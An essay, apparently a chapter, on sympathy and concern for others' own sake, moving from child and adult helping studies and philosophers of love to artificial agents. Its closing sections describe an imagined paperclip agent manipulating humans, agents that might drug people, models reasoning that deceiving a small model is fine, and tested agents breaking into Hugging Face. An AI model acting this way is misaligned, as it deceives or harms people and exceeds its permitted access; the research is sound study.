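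### Toddlers who see someone helped

Young children are less likely than students to be managing their reputations. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped. They do so without a reward, even if they have to leave a new toy or climb over obstacles. In a 2008 experiment, rewarding children of 20 months for helping seemed to make them less likely to help later.

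Such children could still enjoy being the one who helps. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tested this in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012). They measured the children's pupils, which widen when people are aroused. In the study, 36 two-year-olds watched an adult who needed help to get an object. Some were free to help. Others had to stay where they were and saw either another person help or nobody help.

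The children's pupils were about the same size after they helped as after they saw someone else help, and larger if nobody had helped. The children seem to have wanted the adult to get help, whoever gave it. If they had mainly wanted to help the adult themselves, they should have stayed aroused when someone else did it. This resembles Batson's finding that participants with high empathy were pleased to learn that someone no longer needed their help.

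Pupil size does not show why the children wanted the adult to be helped. A child may find it unpleasant to watch an adult struggle, and another person's help would end that unpleasantness as well as the child's own help would. Or the child may like to see an interrupted task completed. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that children help to get credit, but not against the idea that they help to end their own distress. Researchers have tested the second idea more directly with adults.

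Parents may also have rewarded the children for helping in the past. Even so, if the children now want other people to fare well, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, would call them altruistic in a "non-classical" way.

### Which selfish explanations survive

In their 2010 chapter on altruism, the philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder find neither side's evolutionary arguments convincing, but are more hopeful about social psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which draws on this chapter, Batson and others have made two popular selfish explanations of helping much less plausible. One is that people help because they fear others' disapproval. The other, which Stocks's experiment helped to weaken, is that people help to end their own distress.

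According to the entry, psychologists have not properly tested one selfish explanation for helping, which is fear of God. A sealed envelope hides a participant's refusal from Janet, but an all-knowing God would still see it. If participants believe that God is more likely to punish them for refusing someone who arouses their empathy, the experiments on secrecy do not rule out self-interest. Researchers could test for this motive by comparing believers with people who do not expect divine punishment. If empathy increases helping just as much among people who do not expect punishment, fear of God cannot be the general explanation.

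Several selfish motives could also work together. Cialdini and colleagues object that Batson's group eliminated them one at a time and in different situations. One participant might have helped Elaine to escape distress, while another might have befriended Janet to avoid guilt. Batson replies that no known combination of selfish motives accounts for all the results. This is reasonable for the explanations proposed so far, but someone may think of a better one.

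Even if all selfish explanations fail, people may help for reasons other than concern for another's own sake. They may want to follow a moral principle or social custom as an end in itself, or they may help out of habit, with no further aim. Any of these would refute psychological egoism, but none is sympathy. A student who offers to take Elaine's shocks because she thinks it is her turn to suffer may care very little about Elaine. According to the encyclopedia entry, defenders of altruism have hardly begun to rule out such motives.

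Many of these experiments used few participants, which makes their results less reliable. Larger studies give some support to the link between empathy and helping. William McAuliffe and colleagues found a clear link in a 2018 online study of 680 people. A 2020 analysis of many experiments by McAuliffe and others found that telling people to stay objective reduced their concern, but telling them to imagine the other's feelings did not significantly raise it above its usual level. What Batson called high empathy may therefore be close to most people's ordinary response to someone in need.

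Not every study finds that empathy makes people generous. In 2019, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and Gari Walkowitz tried to induce empathy in people who were dividing real money with another player, but the attempt had no effect on how much they gave. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz also warn that participants asked how sympathetic they feel may guess what answer the researchers want.

The distinction between concern and distress has held up better. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) still treats catching another person's emotion and feeling concern for that person as separate parts of empathy. In research on charitable giving, people who feel more emotional empathy tend to give more (a correlation of 0.27), whereas personal distress has little connection with giving (0.09). If people gave mainly to relieve their own distress, we would expect distress to correlate more strongly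 with giving.

The evidence therefore makes it likely that empathic concern often leads people to help, and not just because they want to escape distress or avoid disapproval. It does not establish that they want the other person to fare well as an end in itself. Richard Kraut's Stanford Encyclopedia entry on altruism similarly concludes that experiments cast doubt on psychological egoism but have not ended the controversy.

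## Concern for another's own sake in recent philosophy

Experiments have not settled whether anyone wants another person to fare well as an end in itself. Philosophers can still ask what such concern would be, and several have recently used it to define love or sympathy. As accounts of sympathy, their definitions should exclude the farmer who sprays his wheat for the income. They should include Grace, a nurse who earns £150 a shift looking after an old man named Walter in his home and has become devoted to him. They should also include Daniel, who sees a woman collapse at a railway station and loses a day's pay by staying with her until her family arrives.

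The alignment definition handles these cases badly. It counts the farmer as sympathetic, and it counts Grace as sympathetic only because her job will end when Walter dies, which has nothing to do with her devotion. Daniel gains nothing from the woman's recovery, so the definition gives no reason to call him sympathetic.

### Love for one person in particular

Harry Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, defines love, roughly, as disinterested concern for the flourishing of what one loves. He contrasts it with caring about a woman's wellbeing only because she must be in good shape to be helpful, which is how the farmer cares about his wheat. Frankfurt also thinks love depends more on the will than on feeling. After a long night, Grace may be too tired to feel anything for Walter, but she still loves him if his needs govern what she does.

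Frankfurt says that a lover in this sense can accept no substitute for what she loves, whereas someone devoted to helping the sick for their own sakes may not mind which sick people she helps. If Grace's agency moved her to another patient and she never thought of Walter again, Frankfurt would call her concern charity, not love. Daniel's concern is also impersonal, since he would have stayed with anyone who collapsed. Frankfurt's account of love would therefore be too narrow as a definition of sympathy.

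Daniel's case also shows that willingness to accept a substitute is not always a sign of self-interest. The merchant who wanted his supplier to recover would have been content with another supplier, even if the first still had a fever. Daniel would have helped a different woman just as readily, but now that he is helping this one, he won't be content until she is safe.

### Concern that benefits the person who has it

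Frankfurt thinks that loving is good for the lover, because a life with nothing to love would be empty. He argues that needing someone to love does not make love selfish, because people get this benefit only if they really love, which means caring about the other for the other's sake. He imagines a man telling a woman that loving her is the only thing that makes his life worth living. If she believes him, she is unlikely to conclude that he is just using her.

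Frankfurt's lover therefore meets the constitutive version of the alignment definition, since he benefits when the woman he loves does well. But as Butler would expect, he benefits only because he already loves her.

Frankfurt goes further and says that a lover identifies with the beloved, so that her interests become his own. Lopez-Cantero (2022), in *Non-harmonious love*, reports Bennett Helm's objection that such a lover would be attending only to his own interests. Helm describes his pride when his wife wins a bagpiping competition. Bagpiping is not part of what makes his own life worth living, and he cares about it only because it matters to her.

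Whiting (2025) also rejects the claim that love requires identification, and criticises Frankfurt for treating Agamemnon's sacrifice of his daughter Iphigenia as a sacrifice of himself. Aristotle and the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch understood love as concern for another person as distinct from oneself. Their view fits the story better because Iphigenia was the one who died, although Agamemnon may have suffered terribly.

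If gain doesn't rule out concern, Grace's wages are no evidence that she lacks it. Richard Kraut's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism calls an act altruistic in the *weak* sense if the agent does it at least partly because it benefits someone else. An act is altruistic in the *strong* sense if the agent does it despite expecting it to reduce their own wellbeing to some extent. Grace's ordinary shifts can be altruistic in the weak sense. If she gives up her evening to sit with Walter because he is frightened, she may also be altruistic in the strong sense. The farmer's spraying is not altruistic in either sense.

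Kraut also describes a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat. He acts purely for someone else's benefit and gives up nothing. Concern therefore does not require sacrifice, though sacrifice can be good evidence of it.

Kraut distinguishes altruism from moral motives, as when someone returns a borrowed book on time just because they promised to. If Grace turned Walter in bed every two hours only because she had agreed to, she would be acting from what Sen called commitment, not from concern for Walter.

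### Wanting someone's good for their sake

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Stephen Darwall (2002) argues that an ultimate desire for someone to fare well is not enough for concern, because people might acquire such a desire on a whim, or by association, as Mill's miser comes to want money for its own sake. For example, a man might want his widowed neighbour to have a good life for no further reason, much as he wants the local football team to stay unbeaten. If she fell ill, he would be disappointed, whereas someone who cared about her would be sad for her. Darwall thinks an unsatisfied desire does not explain that sadness.

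Malbois quotes Darwall's 1998 definition of sympathy as a feeling that responds to an apparent threat to someone's good, has that person as its object, and involves concern for that person for their own sake. The definition covers both Grace and Daniel but not the farmer, who is concerned about the wheat for the sake of his income.

Darwall and Frankfurt disagree about where a person's importance comes from. Frankfurt thinks his children are precious to him because he loves them, and suspects he would go on loving them even if they turned out to be wicked. Darwall thinks that caring about people means seeing them as worth caring about, and that their wellbeing is a reason to help because they have this worth. Darwall's view fits Daniel's case better, because Daniel would have had the same reason to stop for the woman at the station even if he had been in too much of a hurry to care.

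Darwall also uses care to explain wellbeing. In his *rational care theory*, something is good for a person if one ought to want it for that person insofar as one cares about them. He gives the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends could agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether this illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks their disagreement could only be about whether to want it for the novelist's sake.

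The theory also separates what is good for people from what they value. A depressed man may agree that he would be better off going out with friends, but ask why that matters. A friend who empathised with him would imagine how worthless he feels, while one who sympathised would see him and his wellbeing as important.

If Darwall is right, the alignment definition has the further problem that we would need to understand caring before we could apply it. The definition refers to B's wellbeing and A's self-interest, and on Darwall's view both are what one ought to want for a person insofar as one cares about that person.

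Darwall's own theory also invites a charge of circularity. Metapsychology's review of *Welfare and Rational Care* asks how he can refer to care without presupposing some reference to welfare. If caring about Walter is just wanting him to fare well, and faring well is getting what a caring person ought to want for him, we have explained neither. Darwall replies that care needs no definition because it is a natural psychological state that we can pick out without one, just as people could talk about water before they knew what it was made of. He also points out that we explain Grace's desire for Walter's good by saying that she cares about him, never the reverse.

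This reply may rescue the theory of wellbeing, but it means Darwall identifies concern without analysing it. He relies on psychological research on empathy and sympathy to show that such concern exists, and that research has not ruled out every selfish explanation of it.

Griffin (2006), in *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care*, is unsure whether words such as "welfare", "interest" and "benefit" all express one notion. A promotion might be in a woman's interest yet make her miserable, and a single question about what to want for her may not cover both facts. Wolf (2006), in *Deconstructing Welfare*, observes that Darwall offers two logically independent accounts, one of what welfare is and one of which lives are good. We could therefore accept his link between welfare and care but reject his view that the best life consists of activities in which people appreciate things of value.

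In *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006), Raz shares much of this view of the good life. Earlier, in *The role of well-being* (2004), he examined the suggestion that caring about people means caring about their wellbeing. Parents' relationships with their grown children give some reason to doubt it. In Darwall's example, a toddler's refusal to eat broccoli matters to a parent only as a sign of what is good for the child, but a grown child's wishes count for something in themselves. Darwall classes giving weight to those wishes as respect, which he distinguishes from care. But a mother who helps her son open a restaurant that she expects to exhaust him may feel that she is acting out of love. If she is right, caring about someone involves more than wanting their wellbeing.

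### What it is to feel for someone

Malbois thinks Darwall was wrong to treat sympathy as a single emotion. On her account, we sympathise whenever we have an emotion whose *focus* is another person, so we can sympathise by being sad, angry, relieved or happy for someone. An emotion's focus is whatever we care about that makes the emotion intelligible. It can differ from the emotion's *object*, which is what the emotion is about.

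The man who feared for his ex-partner because he needed a childminder had an emotion about someone else, but its focus was his own plans. Malbois also describes the reverse. Eloise is boarding a plane and worries that it will crash. The object of her fear is her own injury or death, but she is afraid for her children, who need her. We can't tell whether either person is sympathetic just from knowing whom the feared accident would injure.

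The focus of an emotion also affects what people do. Malbois imagines looking after a small nephew who is riding his tricycle towards a table with a ceramic statue on it. Whether someone catches the boy or the statue depends on which one they are afraid for. Similarly, an insurance policy calms the farmer's fear of blight because that fear is for his income, but it would not calm Grace's fear that Walter has pneumonia.

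This account fits Daniel well. Malbois says that most people care at least a little about strangers, which is enough for brief emotions on their behalf. Someone who has seen a motorcyclist lying in the road will usually feel some relief on hearing later that he is well. The account fits less well when Grace is too tired to feel anything. Malbois could say that sympathy comes and goes even when concern lasts for years. Grace would then still care about Walter while too tired to sympathise, and her caring would dispose her to be worried or glad for him when she has rested.

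### Care that survives inconvenience

Philip Pettit argued in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that giving love requires both giving care and being disposed to give it in other circumstances, including unlikely or inconvenient ones. In *Restating the claims* (2018), he allows some exceptions, for cases in which the other person no longer needs care, something more important prevents it, or illness has made the lover incapable of it. But in Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen is attached to a man she believes is called Ernest. If she would drop him on learning that his name was Jack, she would not be giving him love.

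Pettit explains why we want care to be secure as well as likely. People are satisfied with improving their chances against natural dangers such as viruses, for example with a vaccine. When we depend on another person's will, we also want protection against changes of mind that we have no reason to expect. A loving disposition gives some of this protection, because lovers don't keep asking whether they could do better for themselves.

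The farmer's care for the wheat fails this requirement once the price of treatment rises. Daniel has no attachment to the woman at the station, but Pettit thinks virtues such as kindness make similar demands. Daniel would be less kind than he seems if he stopped to help her only because she was well dressed.

An interest can also be very robust. Suppose a trust with ample funds and fixed terms pays Victor £50,000 for every year in which independent doctors find his wife Rosa healthy and content. Victor nurses Rosa through illnesses and moves to another city for her career. He would do the same in almost any circumstances that might arise, so his care is more reliable than that of many loving husbands.

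Pettit can still deny that Victor loves Rosa. If the trust collapsed, Victor would stop looking after her, and for Pettit it doesn't matter how improbable that is. We could stipulate that the trust cannot collapse, so that no change of circumstances would separate Victor's interest from Rosa's wellbeing. But Pettit also requires that the care come from a loving disposition, not opportunism, and Victor is thinking about the money.

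Pettit excuses people who have lost their disposition to care, so one might object that he must also excuse a gold-digger who stops caring when the money runs out. Pettit answers that the gold-digger still has the disposition to sponge on someone even when that person is no longer rich. This seems right, but it identifies the disposition by what the gold-digger wants. The robustness of someone's care therefore can't by itself distinguish love from aligned interest. We also need to know why they give it.

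### Partners who do not look at the cost

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man reasons that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt thinks that if the man loves her, he should need no thoughts at all before jumping in.

In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use game theory to explain why people value this. In each round of their *envelope game*, the first player receives an envelope containing a temptation to let the second player down. The first player chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

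Suppose Omar helps Leila on her market stall every Saturday, and each of them gains 10 a week from this. Every week, Omar also gets a sealed offer of other work, which is worth 20 to him nine times in ten and 100 otherwise. If he takes it, he loses that week's 10, Leila loses 100, and she ends the arrangement. After each week in which he helps, the arrangement has an 80 per cent chance of continuing, so it should last five weeks on average and be worth 50 to him.

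An offer of 100 is worth losing 50 for, but an offer of 20 is not. If Omar reads the offers, he will help until the large one comes. In ten typical weeks Leila would gain 90 and lose 100, so she would do better without him. She can avoid this by leaving as soon as he opens an envelope. The table shows Omar's expected total earnings.

| What Omar does | Leila leaves only if he lets her down | Leila leaves if he looks or lets her down |
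|---|---|---|
| Helps without looking | 50 | 50 |
| Looks, and always helps | 50 | 10 |
| Looks, and takes only the large offer | 67.9 | 19 |
| Takes the first offer, whatever it is | 28 | 28 |

When Leila leaves anyone who looks, Omar does best by leaving the envelopes shut. Let *a* be what he gains from a week of helping, *w* the chance that the arrangement continues, *L* and *H* the small and large temptations, and *p* the chance of the small one. Helping without looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone, when

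a / (1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H

In this example, 50 is more than 28. If Leila lets him look, he will keep helping only when

a / (1 − w) ≥ H

This fails because 50 is less than 100. Partners who don't calculate are therefore most valuable when large temptations are rare and giving in to them does serious harm. If the largest offer were worth 40, Omar would never take it, and Leila would have no reason to mind if he looked.

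Nobody has to work this out for helping without looking to spread. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread by learning or evolution, and helping without looking often became established under the conditions that the formula predicts. They cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitated. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) extend the idea to people who interact only once.

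Hoffman and colleagues conclude that genuine altruism is possible, because people who attend only to the benefits for others win enough trust to make up for what they give up. But the model describes only what Omar finds out and leaves out what he wants, so he may keep the envelopes shut because he cares about Leila or because he is following a policy, like O'Keefe's Epicurean. Caring about Leila would be one effective way to avoid thinking about the offers.

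The explanation also requires that other people can tell when someone is calculating, for example from their questions or hesitation. Wheat cannot notice a farmer checking the price of fungicide or leave him for doing so, so the model gives people a reason to stop calculating about their friends but not about their crops. It also applies only when people calculate what they themselves would lose, and Walter would still want Grace to calculate his dose of morphine very carefully.

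### A gardener and an old pear tree

The crop example left open whether sympathy seems out of place because of the farmer's motive or because of the wheat. We can separate these explanations by comparing two people who grow pear trees. An orchard owner cuts down each tree when its fruit earns less than its upkeep costs. A gardener spends £80 a year pruning and propping up an old tree that stopped bearing fruit long ago. She seems to care about her tree in a way that the orchard owner does not care about his. Since the trees are alike, the difference must lie in their motives.

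The gardener's motive could still be enjoyment of the blossom, or a wish to grow a perfect specimen. Kraut describes a reader who wants James Joyce's *Ulysses* to have good readers because the novel deserves them, without caring whether they benefit from it. Similarly, the gardener could care about excellence in pear trees without caring how any tree fares.

A gardener's feelings about her tree do not settle whether she cares about it for its own sake. Lopez-Cantero reports that Helm explains caring with the example of someone who cares about tomato plants, and so is angry when rabbits eat them, worried in a cold spring, and excited when the fruit ripens. A grower who wanted only to sell the tomatoes could have all these feelings. Better evidence would be the gardener's response if she were offered a chemical that would give her tree magnificent blossom for five years and then kill it. If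 she refuses it, and after moving abroad pays someone to water the tree in droughts she will never hear about, she probably wants the tree itself to do well.

Whether this is concern for the tree's *wellbeing* depends on whether a tree has any. Paul Taylor argued in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) that every living thing has a good of its own. Trees have no desires or feelings, but we harm them if we crush their roots with a bulldozer. Taylor thought machines are different, because their purposes come from the people who make them. On this view, blight is bad for wheat in a way that rust is not bad for a gate. Wheat is a less clear case than a wild tree because breeders have shaped it for human purposes, but blight can still stop it from growing and setting seed.

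A critic can accept all this and reply that nothing matters to a tree. Darwall would agree that nothing can be good or bad *to* something without feelings, but he thinks things might still be good or bad *for* it. He says that if we can sensibly care about species or natural places for their own sakes, they have a welfare. By the same reasoning, a pear tree would have a welfare if the gardener's concern for it makes sense.

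The word "sensibly" matters because concern can rest on a mistake. A child who tucks a doll into bed may really want it to be warm, but the doll has no wellbeing. The gardener need not make that kind of mistake. She knows that her tree feels nothing, and she is right that a drought could kill it. Philosophers disagree about whether this danger is a reason to want the tree to live for its own sake. Her devotion can't resolve that disagreement, but it does suggest that a person can have this kind of concern for a plant.

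The crop is a counterexample to the alignment definition only if wheat has a good of its own. Victor's case is a counterexample either way, because he looks after Rosa for the money, and she can certainly fare well or badly.

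## Sympathy in artificial agents, 2009 to 2026

Victor nurses his wife because a trust pays him to, but he could still come to love her. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Sympathetic Minds*, on the website Read the Sequences, described an agent that might look after people just as carefully but would never care about them. The question about crops came up when byrnema was discussing this essay.

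### An agent that wants only paperclips

Yudkowsky says that a brain is too complex to work out from scratch, so people understand one another by making their own brain behave like the other person's and seeing what it does. He calls this empathy. By sympathy he means also smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt, which byrnema's definition did not require. He suggests that sympathy evolved among relatives and later spread to allies because it leads to many kinds of help. An animal that winces when its allies wince has a reason to prevent whatever hurts them, whereas an urge to feed them would lead only to feeding.

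An artificial agent could build a separate model of a human being, kept apart from its own goals, instead of using its own mind as the model. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always does whatever will produce the most paperclips, but is not yet powerful enough to get them without human help. To this agent, he says, humans are "just machines with pressable buttons". It predicts how people will react to it and acts to make them feel well disposed towards it, and it may display a smile if that helps.

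Suppose the agent runs a factory whose staff make 1,000 boxes of paperclips a week when they are well and 600 when they have flu. Vaccinating them costs as much as 100 boxes, so the agent does it. Then it acquires robots that can make the 1,000 boxes without any staff. Vaccination would now cost 100 boxes and save none, so the agent stops. It can still predict how ill the staff will be as well as before. The agent had a stake in their health until the robots arrived, but it never sympathised with them.

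This stake may not be self-interest in the strict sense. Yudkowsky says the agent does not feel happy when it makes paperclips. If nothing makes its life go better or worse, the staff's health serves its goal without benefiting the agent, much as the mill owner's prosperity served the woman who bought blankets for a shelter. The alignment definition would then not apply to the agent. But byrnema wanted to say something about any intelligent being, which requires "interest" to include whatever the being aims at. On this broader reading, the agent is sympathetic under the definition until the robots arrive.

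Yudkowsky thinks we could deal with unsympathetic aliens in the same way. They might trade with us and keep treaties because they feared reprisals, but they would see us only as means to their ends.

His argument does not show that caring requires shared feeling. He mentions that a mind's utility function could include a term for someone else's desires, and says only that human sympathy does not work this way. An agent whose goals included the staff's health would keep vaccinating them after the robots came, even if it never winced. It would come closer to caring about them for their own sake than a person who winces and looks away.

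### When one side grows much stronger

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes caring about others from cooperating with them. Caring about people means wanting their lives to go well, while cooperating with them means being honest and fair and respecting their ability to pursue their own goals. Ngo thinks cooperation makes most sense between parties of similar ability, and care towards those who are much less capable, such as infants and animals. He thinks a third attitude, obedience, suits dealing with trustworthy people who are more capable than oneself.

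Even a selfish agent can have reasons to cooperate, for example if it will deal with the same partner again and does not know which time will be the last. While the factory depends on its staff, the agent would lose 1,000 boxes a week in a strike, so it keeps its agreement about wages. Once it has the robots, it would lose nothing in a strike. An agent that cooperated only for the sake of future dealings would therefore stop cooperating as it grew stronger.

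It might continue if it valued fairness for its own sake, as Ngo thinks people do. He adds that under some theories of rational choice, it is rational to cooperate even in a single encounter, because the parties' decisions are logically connected. But such a connection is hard to rely on when the parties reason very differently.

Care does not depend on what the weaker party can do in return. As an agent grows stronger, caring for others can also take a smaller share of its resources. Vaccination costs a tenth of the output of a factory that makes 1,000 boxes a week, but only a ten-thousandth of the output of one that makes a million. An agent with very slight concern for the staff might therefore look after them when it was rich, even if it would have abandoned them when it was poor.

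Ngo points out that care alone can cause conflict between equals, who may disagree about what is good for each other and distrust each other's motives. If one side is much stronger, the other may be unable to resist. An agent that cared only about how happy the staff felt might put a drug in their coffee. If an agent cared only about whether people can achieve their goals and could choose what future people would want, it could give them only wishes that were easy to satisfy.

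### Agents with a partner's needs built in

Some researchers have tried to build agents that help one another. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) describes a simulation based on experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it with another through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, could eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which had none of its own. At each step, an agent with high energy had a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, where it stayed until it ate. If either agent stayed low for ten steps, the run ended.

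The agents learned by reinforcement, which means that they came to repeat whatever earned them reward. They earned it by reducing their *drive*, a measure of how far their energy was from its proper level. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One responded only to its own energy, and another could also observe the Partner's. In the other two, half of the Partner's drive counted towards the Possessor's own:

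D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

One of these could observe the Partner's energy, and the other could not.

Observing the Partner's energy made almost no difference on its own. A Possessor that could see the Partner starving, but whose drive did not depend on the Partner's energy, rarely passed any food. Both versions with the combined drive kept the Partner fed. The one that could not see the Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man found the same contrast when the agents had to carry food to each other along a line or across a field.

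If low energy counts as a drive of 1, the combined drive D is 0.5 when only the Partner is low, and passing food reduces it to 0. When both are low, D is 1.5. Eating reduces it by 1 and passing food by only 0.5, so the Possessor gains more at that step by feeding itself.

This is constitutive alignment by design, because the Partner's need is part of what the Possessor works to reduce. But suppose the Possessor also had a switch that cut the connection between them. When the Partner was hungry, using the switch would reduce D by 0.5, exactly as feeding the Partner would. The Possessor's reward would therefore give it no preference between the two, whereas most of us, in Hutcheson's story about a friend in misery, would rather end the misery than forget it.

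Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, made regard for others a separate setting. Active inference is a theory that explains perception and action by a single aim, roughly that of avoiding surprise. In this model, an agent compares actions mainly by the payoffs it expects, weighted as follows:

V = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

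An agent with a λ of 0 considers only its own payoff, and one with a λ of 1 considers only its partner's. Edgeworth's formula has the same form, and a λ of 0.6 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.5 in his.

The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The formula gives the following values.

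| Choice | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, λ = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, λ = 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, λ = 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, λ = 0.6 | 2 | 1 |

A selfish agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, while an agent with a λ of 0.6 does better by cooperating. In the simulations, pairs of selfish agents never settled into cooperation, even when they learned to model each other. In pairs with a λ of 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

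The table also shows that such an agent is easy to exploit, because it has even more reason to cooperate when its partner defects. Against an opponent that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and went on cooperating. It earned nothing while the opponent earned 5 a round, so it passes the separation test.

Cooperation alone would not have revealed this concern. Albarracin and colleagues also matched an agent with a λ of 0.3 against an opponent that copied its previous move. The agent cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it considered only the current round, and 95 per cent when it looked one round further ahead. Its regard for the opponent was the same in both cases, but it cooperated more when looking ahead because it expected the opponent to return the favour.

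Both teams' formulas are weighted sums, so we cannot tell from them alone whether the partner's good is part of the agent's own good or a separate aim. The imaginary switch is more informative. Suppose an agent with a λ of 0.6 could set it to 0, and foresaw that it would then defect. It would judge that outcome by its present λ, so its partner's losses would count against using the switch. The Possessor's reward, by contrast, depends on its drive after the connection has gone. The agent with the separate λ setting is therefore more like someone who refuses a drug that would end his attachment to a depressed colleague.

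In this respect, the program's aim has the structure of concern for another's own sake. But a payoff in a game is not wellbeing, and nothing suggests that such a simple program wants anything. Albarracin and colleagues set λ themselves and leave open what separates this computed empathy from genuine concern. They suspect that genuine concern would require an agent to have social needs of its own, which it could satisfy only if its partners fared well. Such needs would bring the agent closer to constitutive alignment.

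### A sympathy reward in the brain

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes studies how human concern for others arises, partly to learn how to build AI that has it. In 2025 he proposed that a circuit deep in the brain, still hypothetical, produces what he calls *sympathy reward*. It gives us pleasure when our friends and people we admire seem happy, and displeasure when they seem to suffer. Thinking about them can trigger it, even when they are far away.

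Such a reward makes another person's happiness good for us, which is constitutive alignment. Byrnes accepts that it also gives us a reason to ignore suffering. We can look away, or persuade ourselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. To explain why they do, he suggests that we enjoy imagining that others admire our compassion, that anxiety keeps our attention on the friend, and that love may play a part.

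But Byrnes distinguishes rewards from desires. On his account, an idea that was in our mind just before a reward comes to seem good in itself. A girl who feels pleasure whenever her little brother stops crying may come to want him to be comfortable, without thinking of her own pleasure. She would then have an ultimate desire for his good, caused by the reward. This resembles Gay's theory of how we come to love things that were first useful to us.

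Byrnes thinks such a desire disappears if it stops predicting reward, much as Slote expected. As in the case of Ruth, who kept nursing her husband after his income had gone, this would show what sustains the desire but not what is desired. We therefore could not tell from the reward alone whether an AI trained with a sympathy reward had come to care about people for their own sake or had only learned to avoid noticing that they were unhappy.

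The reward would not make the AI respect people's wishes either. Byrnes says that sympathy gives us some motive to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, but that our desire for their approval usually outweighs that motive.

### How language models treat one another

Developers do not give today's language models an explicit λ, so researchers have to infer the models' dispositions from their behavior. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies how models treat other models. It defines *welfare regard* as a tendency to take into account the good or harm one may do to others, for those others' sake and not because they are useful. A model that helped another only because it needed the other's work would not have welfare regard under this definition.

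The researchers, who worked with the AI company Anthropic, tested five models in seven settings. In one, a model managed another model that received abusive comments about the code it was writing, and the researchers recorded whether the manager comforted it. In another, a model was using all of a shared computer's capacity when a second model arrived, which could do nothing unless the first gave up some of its jobs. In a third, a model working on its own task saw messages from another that was struggling with a mathematical proof. In a fourth, a user asked a model to design experiments that might harm the models used as subjects, for instance by giving them impossible tasks.

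Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38 per cent of the time, averaged across the settings, and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. The models' ranking differed considerably between settings. Grok 4.3, for example, almost never comforted anyone, but it was the most likely to give up its own jobs on the shared computer.

In further tests, the researchers asked Claude to monitor a conversation in which one agent was being harsh to another, and told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. Claude always intervened when the number was below three and did so less often as the number rose towards 200, though the number made a difference in only three of the six conversations. This is like raising the price of treating the wheat, except that by intervening Claude gave up other work that might have helped other agents, rather than a benefit to itself.

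Claude was also much more likely to leave its own task for a struggling model that expressed great distress than for one that expressed little. When it designed experiments, it raised more concerns about larger models than about smaller ones. When it was asked to deceive a very small model, it reasoned that this "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". These patterns make sense if Claude was considering how much the other model could suffer.

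Other results fit that explanation less well. When agents competed for resources, Claude Opus 4.8 shared them 51 per cent of the time with GPT-5.5 if researchers had labelled it as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15 per cent of the time with another copy of itself labelled as GPT-5.5. Partiality is compatible with concern, since parents care more about their own children than about others. But Claude usually said that it shared to maximise efficiency and refused because it needed to focus on its task.

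Claude's job description mattered even more in a similar setting. Claude nearly always shared when the researchers said its role included allocating capacity among the agents, and almost never when they said its aim was to get through its own backlog. Much of its apparent generosity may therefore have been an attempt to do its job.

Cassel and colleagues claim to measure only *apparent* welfare regard, because the models may have other motives. A model may share with an agent that can offer nothing in return because it sees sharing as a means to some larger goal, and a model that adds safeguards to an experiment may be avoiding anything that looks like harm. They also do not know whether models have any wellbeing, or what would be good for them if they did, a doubt that also applies to the wheat.

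Models may not regard one another as separate. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of them risked their own scores to try out techniques for the others. Cassel and colleagues say this could have been regard for their fellow agents, but the agents may instead have thought of the whole group as themselves. Cialdini proposed something similar about people who help those they feel at one with. One can reply that people have separate bodies and lives, but it is less clear what makes two copies of one model separate individuals.

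### Whose wishes a model follows

Developers train many models by having an automated *grader* score their answers. A model trained this way may learn to do what its users want or whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want, just as the two farmers did while treatment was cheap.

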